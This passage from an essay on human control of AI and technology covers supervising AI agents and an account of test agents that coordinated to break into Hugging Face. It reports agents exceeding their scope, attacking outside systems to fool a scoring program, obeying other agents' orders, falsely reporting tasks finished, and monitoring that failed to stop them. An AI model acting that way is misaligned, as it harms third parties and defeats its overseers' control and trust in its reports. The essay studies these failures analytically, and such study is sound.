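In practice this is closer to the view he rejects than he suggests. On an ordinary night none of the four grounds applies, and the nurse does what the agent recommends. Lange hopes that looking out for exceptions will keep people's skills alive, but looking out for rare exceptions is monitoring again. Some evidence also suggests that skills fade anyway. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors there worked without it, they found a growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the clinics introduced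 it. Other things may have changed over the same months, so this isn't proof. But these doctors had still been handling the instrument themselves, which is much more engaging than watching a screen.

Still, the four grounds help show what is left for people to do, and little of it has to happen at night. During the day, the hospital can check which patients the agent has proved reliable with, keep a record of its errors, and get a second opinion from another system. The fourth ground suits a nurse well because patients may tell her things the agent doesn't know, such as that they took one of their own sleeping pills.

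The argument for deference also applies only to questions of fact. An agent may predict breathing better than any doctor and still have no special standing to decide whether a patient should be drowsy when her son visits. Lange thought few systems in 2025 deserved deference even about facts, since their makers would have to show sustained accuracy and give users a way to spot the exceptions.

### Control set in advance

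In the cases so far, a machine has offered a judgement and a person has accepted or rejected it. An AI agent may take hundreds of small steps without offering anyone a judgement. If the research leader in the example from Baum and colleagues approved each of her agent's replies, she would be doing her own correspondence again, with an extra program to use. But she would miss most of what she cares about if she read only a monthly summary.

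Their proposal is to move most of the supervision to Sheridan's other functions. She plans and teaches before the agent starts, and learns from the record afterwards. The main instrument is a written agenda with four kinds of content, which for her might look like this:

- **Purposes:** answer routine messages and arrange meetings, with supervision of students ahead of press interviews.
- **Limits of authorisation:** decline meetings freely, but never accept a speaking invitation or send anyone a contract.
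- **Considerations:** the group depends on its collaborators' trust, and unpublished work is confidential.
- **Triggers for handing back:** ask her if a message mentions a complaint, or if the agent is unsure who the sender is.

The considerations are the research leader's distal reasons, many of which come with her roles. A human secretary would learn most of them from colleagues, and she could ask him whether he understood why they mattered. Baum and colleagues think neither method is reliable with an AI agent, so she has to write the reasons down.

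A researcher won't think of everything, such as how often her agent would refuse students. Suppose that in one week ten students and thirty other people ask to see her, and the agent turns down nine students and three of the others, each time for a defensible reason. It has turned away 90% of the students and 10% of everyone else. Similarly, the agent may have a good reason each time it forwards a confidential manuscript to another researcher, but after half a dozen times the manuscript is no longer confidential.

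A weekly list would make the first pattern obvious. She could then tell the agent to keep two hours free for students and to ask her before refusing a third student in any week. Baum and colleagues describe this process as a spiral in which each inspection improves the agenda for the next round.

The nine students still didn't get their meetings. A spiral works well if early mistakes do little harm, and a student can usually come next week. It's less attractive on the ward, where a mistake in the first round could kill someone. Baum and colleagues suggest trying out draft agendas in simulation. Doing this with simulated patients would help, but only with the problems somebody thought to simulate.

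The four kinds of failure they distinguish (of specification, translation, compliance and inspection) also help to settle who should answer first. The research leader answers for a poor specification, and the firm that supplied the agent answers for a failure of compliance. The firm also has to explain a failure of translation, such as software that reduces her careful wording to a crude rule. If the weekly list lay unread, inspection failed, and that is her fault, unless the firm gave her a list that no human being could read. (On the view that answerability can be strict, she owes her colleagues an account in all four cases.)

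This paperwork can create an illusion of control. A supervisor may have a well-prepared agenda, a complete log and a signed record of every inspection, and the agent may still do exactly what it would have done without them. Baum and colleagues accept this, and claim only that their framework makes the illusion easier to recognise.

Their account suggests a good test. An agent tracks the agenda only if changing the agenda changes what the agent does. She could delete the line about students for a few simulated weeks, and if the refusals stay the same, the line wasn't affecting them. It's harder to test whether she reads the weekly list carefully, and what is known about monitoring suggests that she won't be doing so by the thirtieth week.

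Baum and colleagues also say that people should put off using agents for high-risk work until the agents can meet these conditions, and they suspect that agents can't yet do so. In one study they cite, some AI agents tested in live use reported that they had finished tasks when they hadn't.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and it had turned off some safeguards for these tests. Each agent had its own task in a closed environment, and OpenAI had not intended the agents to reach the internet or each other.

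METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another research organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Broadly, containment failed because the agents could all use one internal service for installing software and found previously unknown flaws in it.

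Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to fool the scoring program, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. The check they were trying to evade didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

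This happened partly because the agents didn't comply with their instructions. METR found that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified weakness, and that agents joined the attack even though their written reasoning described it as out of scope. But the specification was also poor. A research leader would want her agent to hand back a task it couldn't do. OpenAI now says its agents rarely gave up, and it is training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

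The staff decisions described in OpenAI's longer technical report show that inspection failed several times. In late May, a team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to one of these tests and to the message board. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded the shared service, OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the flaws it had found. The leaders responsible still didn't realise how much the agents were communicating, and the tests restarted on 7 July.

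The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, when Hugging Face shut the agents out. It announced the incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether any of its data had been affected. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, which is fair. OpenAI had software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI believes the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be generous, since OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident. An alert wouldn't necessarily have been enough either, because responders received one on 27 June and let the run continue.

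OpenAI had authority over the agents, had set their tasks, and accepts that it has to answer for what they did. It also had the power to stop them, and it began stopping the tests on 19 July, the day of the alert that its staff took seriously. But from 8 July at the latest, when the agents set up a new message board, nobody knew enough about what they were doing to use that power. So for those eleven days nobody was in charge of the agents, although OpenAI was answerable for them throughout.

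OpenAI accurately describes "dangerous actions that no human directed", but that shouldn't reduce anyone's responsibility. Like the commander who launches a drone without choosing its targets, people at OpenAI chose to create the risk when they ran these tests with fewer safeguards and restarted them after the outage.

Something that looked like authority developed among the agents, though none of them had any authority to give. One handed out hundreds of assignments. Another was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems when it noted in its reasoning that its task didn't include this, and it paused. A third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the second wrote that authorisation had arrived and carried on. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". An agenda that a person writes for a single agent doesn't cover orders from a thousand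 others, and Baum and colleagues leave such cases for later work.

Most of what is known about the human decisions comes from OpenAI, whose staff made them. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, explains in a summary with the same title as METR's report that the agreed scope did not include how effective OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were.

The investigators had a supervision problem too. They had six days on site and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR reports that the agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR found no sign that the agents doing the reading had lied, but couldn't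 rule it out.

The on-call staff of 27 June were the last people who could have stopped the run at that point, and they advised against stopping it. That makes it easy to turn them into a moral crumple zone, but OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules left them unsure what to do. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

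The new rule is an improvement because a tired person no longer has to recognise a disaster from an ambiguous signal before anything stops. Someone still has to decide which alerts count as severe, and OpenAI wants software to eventually shut down the worst cases by itself. The hospital could copy the rule with one change. Instead of stopping after an unexplained alarm, each pump should go back to the last rate a doctor chose, and the nurse should first check the patients whose breathing has changed since then.

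## Whether societies direct their technologies

A hospital can decide what its own pumps do after an alarm, but no single hospital can decide whether medicine as a whole comes to depend on software that a few firms sell. That will result from the separate choices of many hospitals. Something like this happened with cars. Each driver chose when to buy a car and where to drive it, but nobody controlled the combined result. Shops moved to the edge of town and bus companies cut their routes, until people who had never wanted a car needed one to buy food.

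Some writers conclude that people have become instruments of the things they use.

### Tending the machine

Karl Marx wrote in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that a craftsman makes use of a tool, while in the factory "the machine makes use of him". A hand weaver moves the shuttle himself, but in a mill an engine drives it and the worker has to keep up. His skill passes to the machine along with the tool, so the owner can replace him with almost anyone.

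When the British Parliament shortened the factory day, it left mill owners in control of how fast the machines ran. Marx describes how the owners sped the machines up and gave each worker more of them to mind. In 1863 a member of parliament told the House of Commons that one person with two helpers used to mind two looms, and that one person now minded three without help. He said workers were doing twelve hours' work in less than ten.

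The claim that a machine uses a worker is false if taken literally, because a loom has no ends for him to serve. The weaver serves the owner's ends, and the owner uses the loom to make him do so. Marx knew this, and wrote that machinery itself isn't to blame for workers losing their living. He also wrote that workers needed time and experience to learn to attack the way owners used machines instead of the machines.

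Hilarius Bookbinder argues that natural selection works on birds' nests too, because good nests protect the birds that will build similar ones. One could therefore call a bird a nest's way of making another nest. He thinks AI is "using us to evolve" in the same way, since people's choices and feedback shape the next generation of systems. This is a good description of a process that nobody steers, but a nest has no purposes, so the bird isn't its tool. Selection can explain how software might get better at keeping its users without anyone planning it, though the firms that sell it usually do want to keep them.

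In a 2025 speech, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, the writer Cory Doctorow distinguishes two ways of working with a machine. A "centaur" is a person assisted by a machine, such as someone driving a car. A "reverse centaur" is a person who assists a machine. Doctorow's example is a delivery driver whose van has cameras that watch his eyes and mouth, and who loses points for looking in the wrong direction.

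The same software can help workers or set their pace. Doctorow imagines radiologists who each read about 100 x-rays a day. Their hospital could buy software that gives a second opinion, and let them look again whenever its reading differs from theirs, even if they then read only 98. Or it could fire nine-tenths of them and have the rest approve the software's readings at the software's speed, so that a human being takes the blame for its mistakes. Doctorow also insists that AI can't do radiologists' jobs. That claim is risky because the technology keeps improving, but his distinction doesn't depend on it. Even if the software hardly ever missed a tumour, the remaining radiologists would still be working at its pace, and they would be there mainly to take the blame when it was wrong.

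### Pace, purpose and the way out

Ivan Illich, a priest and critic of industrial society, wrote in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) that people had tried to replace slaves with machines and that the machines had enslaved them. He meant that people lacked control, not that they lacked goods. He observed that prisoners in rich countries often have more things and services than their own families do, but no say in how those things are made.

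*Illich 1974*, a set of reading notes on Illich's book, includes his test for a tool that serves its users. Anybody can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they choose. One person's use doesn't prevent another's. Nobody needs a certificate to use it, and nobody has to use it just because it exists. Illich's example was the public telephone, which let anyone with a coin say whatever they wanted to anyone they chose.

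The condition about certificates is too strict. Few patients would want a hospital to let anybody use the scalpels. But the rest of the test fits well with what Marx and Doctorow noticed, and together they suggest three questions to ask about someone who works with a technology or depends on it:

- Who sets the pace?
- Who sets the ends, and can this person change them?
- Can this person stop, at a cost they can bear?

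The radiologist who gets a second opinion from software sets her own pace and can ignore it. The mill worker did badly on all three questions, because his only alternatives were another mill or going hungry. The questions can be answered without deciding whether the machine is an agent. They are also less demanding than the five components of being in charge, since a person using a payphone could do well on them without having any authority over the telephone network. This makes them suitable for the many people who will never be in charge of the systems they rely on.

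In a passage from *The Human Condition* (1958), included in the collection *Masters of Our Tools* (2024), Hannah Arendt argues that toolmakers invented tools mainly to build a world, and only secondarily to make life easier. By "world" she means the lasting things people share, such as buildings and works of art. She thinks the whole debate about whether people are masters or slaves of their machines has gone astray, and that it should be about whether machines still serve "the world and its things" or have begun to destroy them.

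Suppose everyone in a town shops by phone. They order when they like, choose what they want, and could delete the app tomorrow. Each of them does well on the three questions, but if the market hall then closes, together they have lost the place where they used to meet. In the same collection, Antoine de Saint-Exupéry defends the machine as a tool like the plough that helps people who live far apart come together, and he's right that machines build shared things too. Arendt's point is still a good reason to ask the three questions about groups as well as individuals.

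### Ends that change to fit the means

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Langdon Winner uses the term "reverse adaptation" for the adjustment of human ends to fit the available means. People usually imagine that they choose the means to suit their ends and judge the result by what they wanted. Winner gives the example of American college entrance tests, which computers scored from pencil marks in boxes. An official of the testing organisation reported that teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests didn't require it. This could happen without anyone deciding that writing mattered less. In the same way, the goal of keeping patients comfortable on a hospital ward could turn into keeping their pain scores low.

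Winner adds that most people don't use large technologies in the full sense. They enjoy the end product but have no part in setting the goals or choosing the design, and he calls this "utilization".

A society is supposed to correct this through markets and politics. But large systems are expensive and depend on many other systems, so the people who run them try to remove uncertainty. They buy their suppliers, sign long contracts and influence the laws that regulate them. Winner, following the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, goes too far in treating it as common knowledge that markets can't control such firms. Galbraith's examples included General Motors and U.S. Steel, which later lost much of their business to competitors, and General Motors went bankrupt in 2009. Customers did discipline these firms, but it took decades, and car buyers were choosing between cars, not deciding how much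 their towns should depend on cars.

Winner thinks technological societies are governed. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* quotes his proposal to ask what governs them as well as who does, since some constraints may hold "regardless of the specific character of the men who ostensibly hold power". One can check this by seeing what changes when the people at the top are replaced. If a new director with different values runs a hospital exactly as the old one did, something other than the director's values determines how it is run.

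The historian Leo Marx wrote that technology as such "makes nothing happen", and that treating it as a force relieves citizens of difficult decisions. L. M. Sacasas quotes him in *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026) but partly disagrees. Sacasas thinks AI is an environment, which changes even people who use it carefully. His evidence is thin. It includes a report from a reader at a very large company, who says the most careful teams are losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. But he explains well why it gets harder to say whether people can stop using a technology. A person can put down a tool, but she can't easily leave a profession in which every employer expects her to use AI. According to Sacasas, Ivan Illich later judged his own early work inadequate, because people had moved from an age of tools to an age of systems that nobody can stand outside.

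### Heidegger's objection

Martin Heidegger thought that wanting to master technology was part of the problem with it. In "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954), he accepts that technology is a means to human ends, but thinks modern technology is distinctive because it is a way of seeing everything as stock to keep ready for use. To the engineers of a power station, the Rhine is a supply of water pressure. People appear as stock too, and Heidegger cites talk of "human resources" and of the supply of patients for a clinic.

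His objection to the search for control runs roughly like this:

1. Modern technology leads people to see everything as a resource at their disposal.
2. Wanting to master technology means wanting to have technology itself at our disposal.
3. So the wish for mastery expresses the attitude it is supposed to cure.

A manager who wants the ward agent under control may well draw up a plan that treats the agent, the pumps and the night nurse as components. But the second step is doubtful, because people can want control for other reasons. Someone who campaigns to keep a river free of dams needs power over the dam builders, and she wants it because she doesn't think the river is just a supply of water pressure. Controlling a machine so that it won't override a patient's wishes is likewise a way of refusing to treat the patient as stock.

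Heidegger's account is also too general to help anyone choose between technologies. In a 1949 lecture that he later developed into the essay, he called mechanised farming in essence the same as the production of corpses in gas chambers. (He had joined the Nazi Party in 1933.) A theory that groups these together leaves out what matters most about how people treat each other. He was more helpful in a 1955 speech, where he recommended using technical devices while refusing to let them dominate us, though that advice assumes people can still refuse.

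### Too early to know, too late to change

Refusing a technology at the right time is difficult, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what it will do. Once they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

In its first month with the ward agent, the hospital could go back to hand-set pumps in an afternoon, but it has little evidence about whether it should. Eight years later, it might discover that the agent undertreats patients who don't complain. By then the hospital has sold the old pumps, and half the nurses have never set a dose by hand.

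American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and manufacturers designed engines around it for decades. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Workers who made the additive were dying of lead poisoning by 1924, and public health experts warned against putting it in petrol, but the companies kept selling it. Part of the problem of directing a technology early on is therefore whose warnings count, and more research doesn't solve that.

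Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He advised people to expect mistakes, and so to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can notice and correct easily. The hospital could keep the old pumps in a storeroom and have the nurses run the ward by hand one night a month. That costs money and has no visible benefit in most months, so a manager under pressure will want to cut it. The advice also doesn't help with mistakes that nobody can reverse. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, another writer in *Masters of Our Tools*, thinks technology increasingly gives people the power to start irreversible processes. If so, they need to be cautious before they have evidence of harm.

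### Ribbon looms and reactors

Technological determinists think the dilemma hardly matters, because technologies develop by their own logic and societies follow. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whom Winner quotes at length, held that people only record which technique is most efficient, as a machine could, and don't really choose between techniques.

History doesn't support the strong form of this claim. In the seventeenth century, European governments tried to stop the use of the ribbon loom, which let one person weave several ribbons at once. Marx collected the evidence, including a report that the mayor of Danzig had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned. Leiden prohibited the loom after riots, an imperial edict of 1685 banned it throughout Germany, and Hamburg's senate had one burned in public. But Holland allowed it under conditions in 1661, and Saxony allowed it in 1765.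 The bans delayed the loom's adoption for generations in some places, then lapsed.

Later refusals have lasted better. Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf but never opened it, because voters rejected nuclear power by 50.5% to 49.5% in 1978. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and scientists resumed them after agreeing on safety rules in 1975. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Many Amish communities decide together which devices to accept, and some have kept telephones out of the house but allowed a shared one in a shed. This is a rare case of people asking, as Arendt would have, what a technology does to the things they share before deciding how to use it.

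These examples are successes, and a list of failed attempts would probably be longer. The successes also had advantages. Austria could do without nuclear power even though Czechoslovakia went on to open reactors near the border, and chemical companies could sell substitutes. But when a city banned the ribbon loom, its weavers had to compete with cheaper ribbons from elsewhere. A weaker form of determinism therefore still holds, in that refusing a technology puts a society at a disadvantage when its rivals accept it.

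### Losing influence by degrees

Jan Kulveit and co-authors apply this weaker idea to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, and without any single dramatic advance. The mechanism is roughly this:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
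2. AI systems become able to do more and more of what institutions need people for.
3. Competition pushes each firm and government to make the replacement, because those that don't fall behind.
4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them.
5. Losses in one area weaken resistance in others, as when firms that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws.
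6. In the end people can't recover their influence, and the result may be an existential catastrophe.

Governments that rely on oil revenue are a partial comparison for the fourth step. They need less tax from their citizens, and some of them listen to their citizens less. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. So institutions can keep serving people they depend on less, at least if those people secured their rights beforehand.

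*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques this scenario and a similar one, noting that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a long time while firms still needed people for most things, the second step would fail and institutions would have time to adapt. This objection makes the argument conditional on continued progress but doesn't refute it.

Another objection is that people with reliable AI advisers would see what was happening and ask for help preventing it. But a warning isn't always enough. The owner of the last firm that employs people may understand the whole process and still have to dismiss them to stay in business. Advisers would help more if they also made it easier for firms and voters to reach agreements that held.

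Critics can also reply that people would still own property and vote. This is probably their best reply, since pensioners get by on their savings and votes even though nobody needs their work. But pensioners depend on a state that other people's work supports, and on the laws it enforces. Nobody has seen whether such laws would last if hardly anyone's work were needed.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a simpler path, in which AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't afford to live. A government could prevent this by paying everyone an income. People would then be fed, but they would depend on the government's goodwill and be safe only while the payments continued. They would have the same worth as before, but much less power to make anyone respect it.

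### Who "we" are

When people say that "we" should prevent this, they could mean the public, its governments or the people who run a few firms. Illich thought that replacing the managers of large systems would change nothing, since a new elite would claim an even stronger right to the same power. He wanted political agreements to limit the tools themselves.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported three days after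 the essay that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied the industry didn't need to slow down together.

Even if the heads of these firms want a slower pace, each has a reason to keep racing. Suppose that each of six firms gains 3 by racing, and that each firm that races lowers the payoff of all six, including its own, by 1. Whatever the others do, a firm is better off by 3 − 1 = 2 if it races. But if all six race, each ends up with 3 − 6 = −3, when it could have had 0 if none had raced. Each firm controls only its own laboratory, so none controls the outcome. This calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone outside the six firms.

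Anthropic had already faced this pressure. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that in February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

An agreement removes the temptation only if a firm would lose more by breaking it than the 2 it would gain. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These provisions could make a company's failures easier to discover, but none of them limits how fast companies develop AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary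 and no court can enforce it. He promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. A few days later, he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

A binding agreement among the companies would control their combined pace, but it wouldn't put the public in charge. Six executives would set the pace for everyone, and they might choose one that suited them, for example by keeping new competitors out. This is why competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Governments have a better claim to decide, and OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules that month. But a national government answers only to its own voters, and most of the people affected by American AI companies can't vote in the United States.

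The companies can control the pace, since they have the power to stop, at least for a time. Also in September, OpenAI said it was pausing the training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. But the companies have no authority from the people who would bear the risk, and those people can't hold them accountable for how they use that power. The Austrians who voted to keep Zwentendorf shut had no say over the reactors across the border, but their own government had asked them and had to accept the result.
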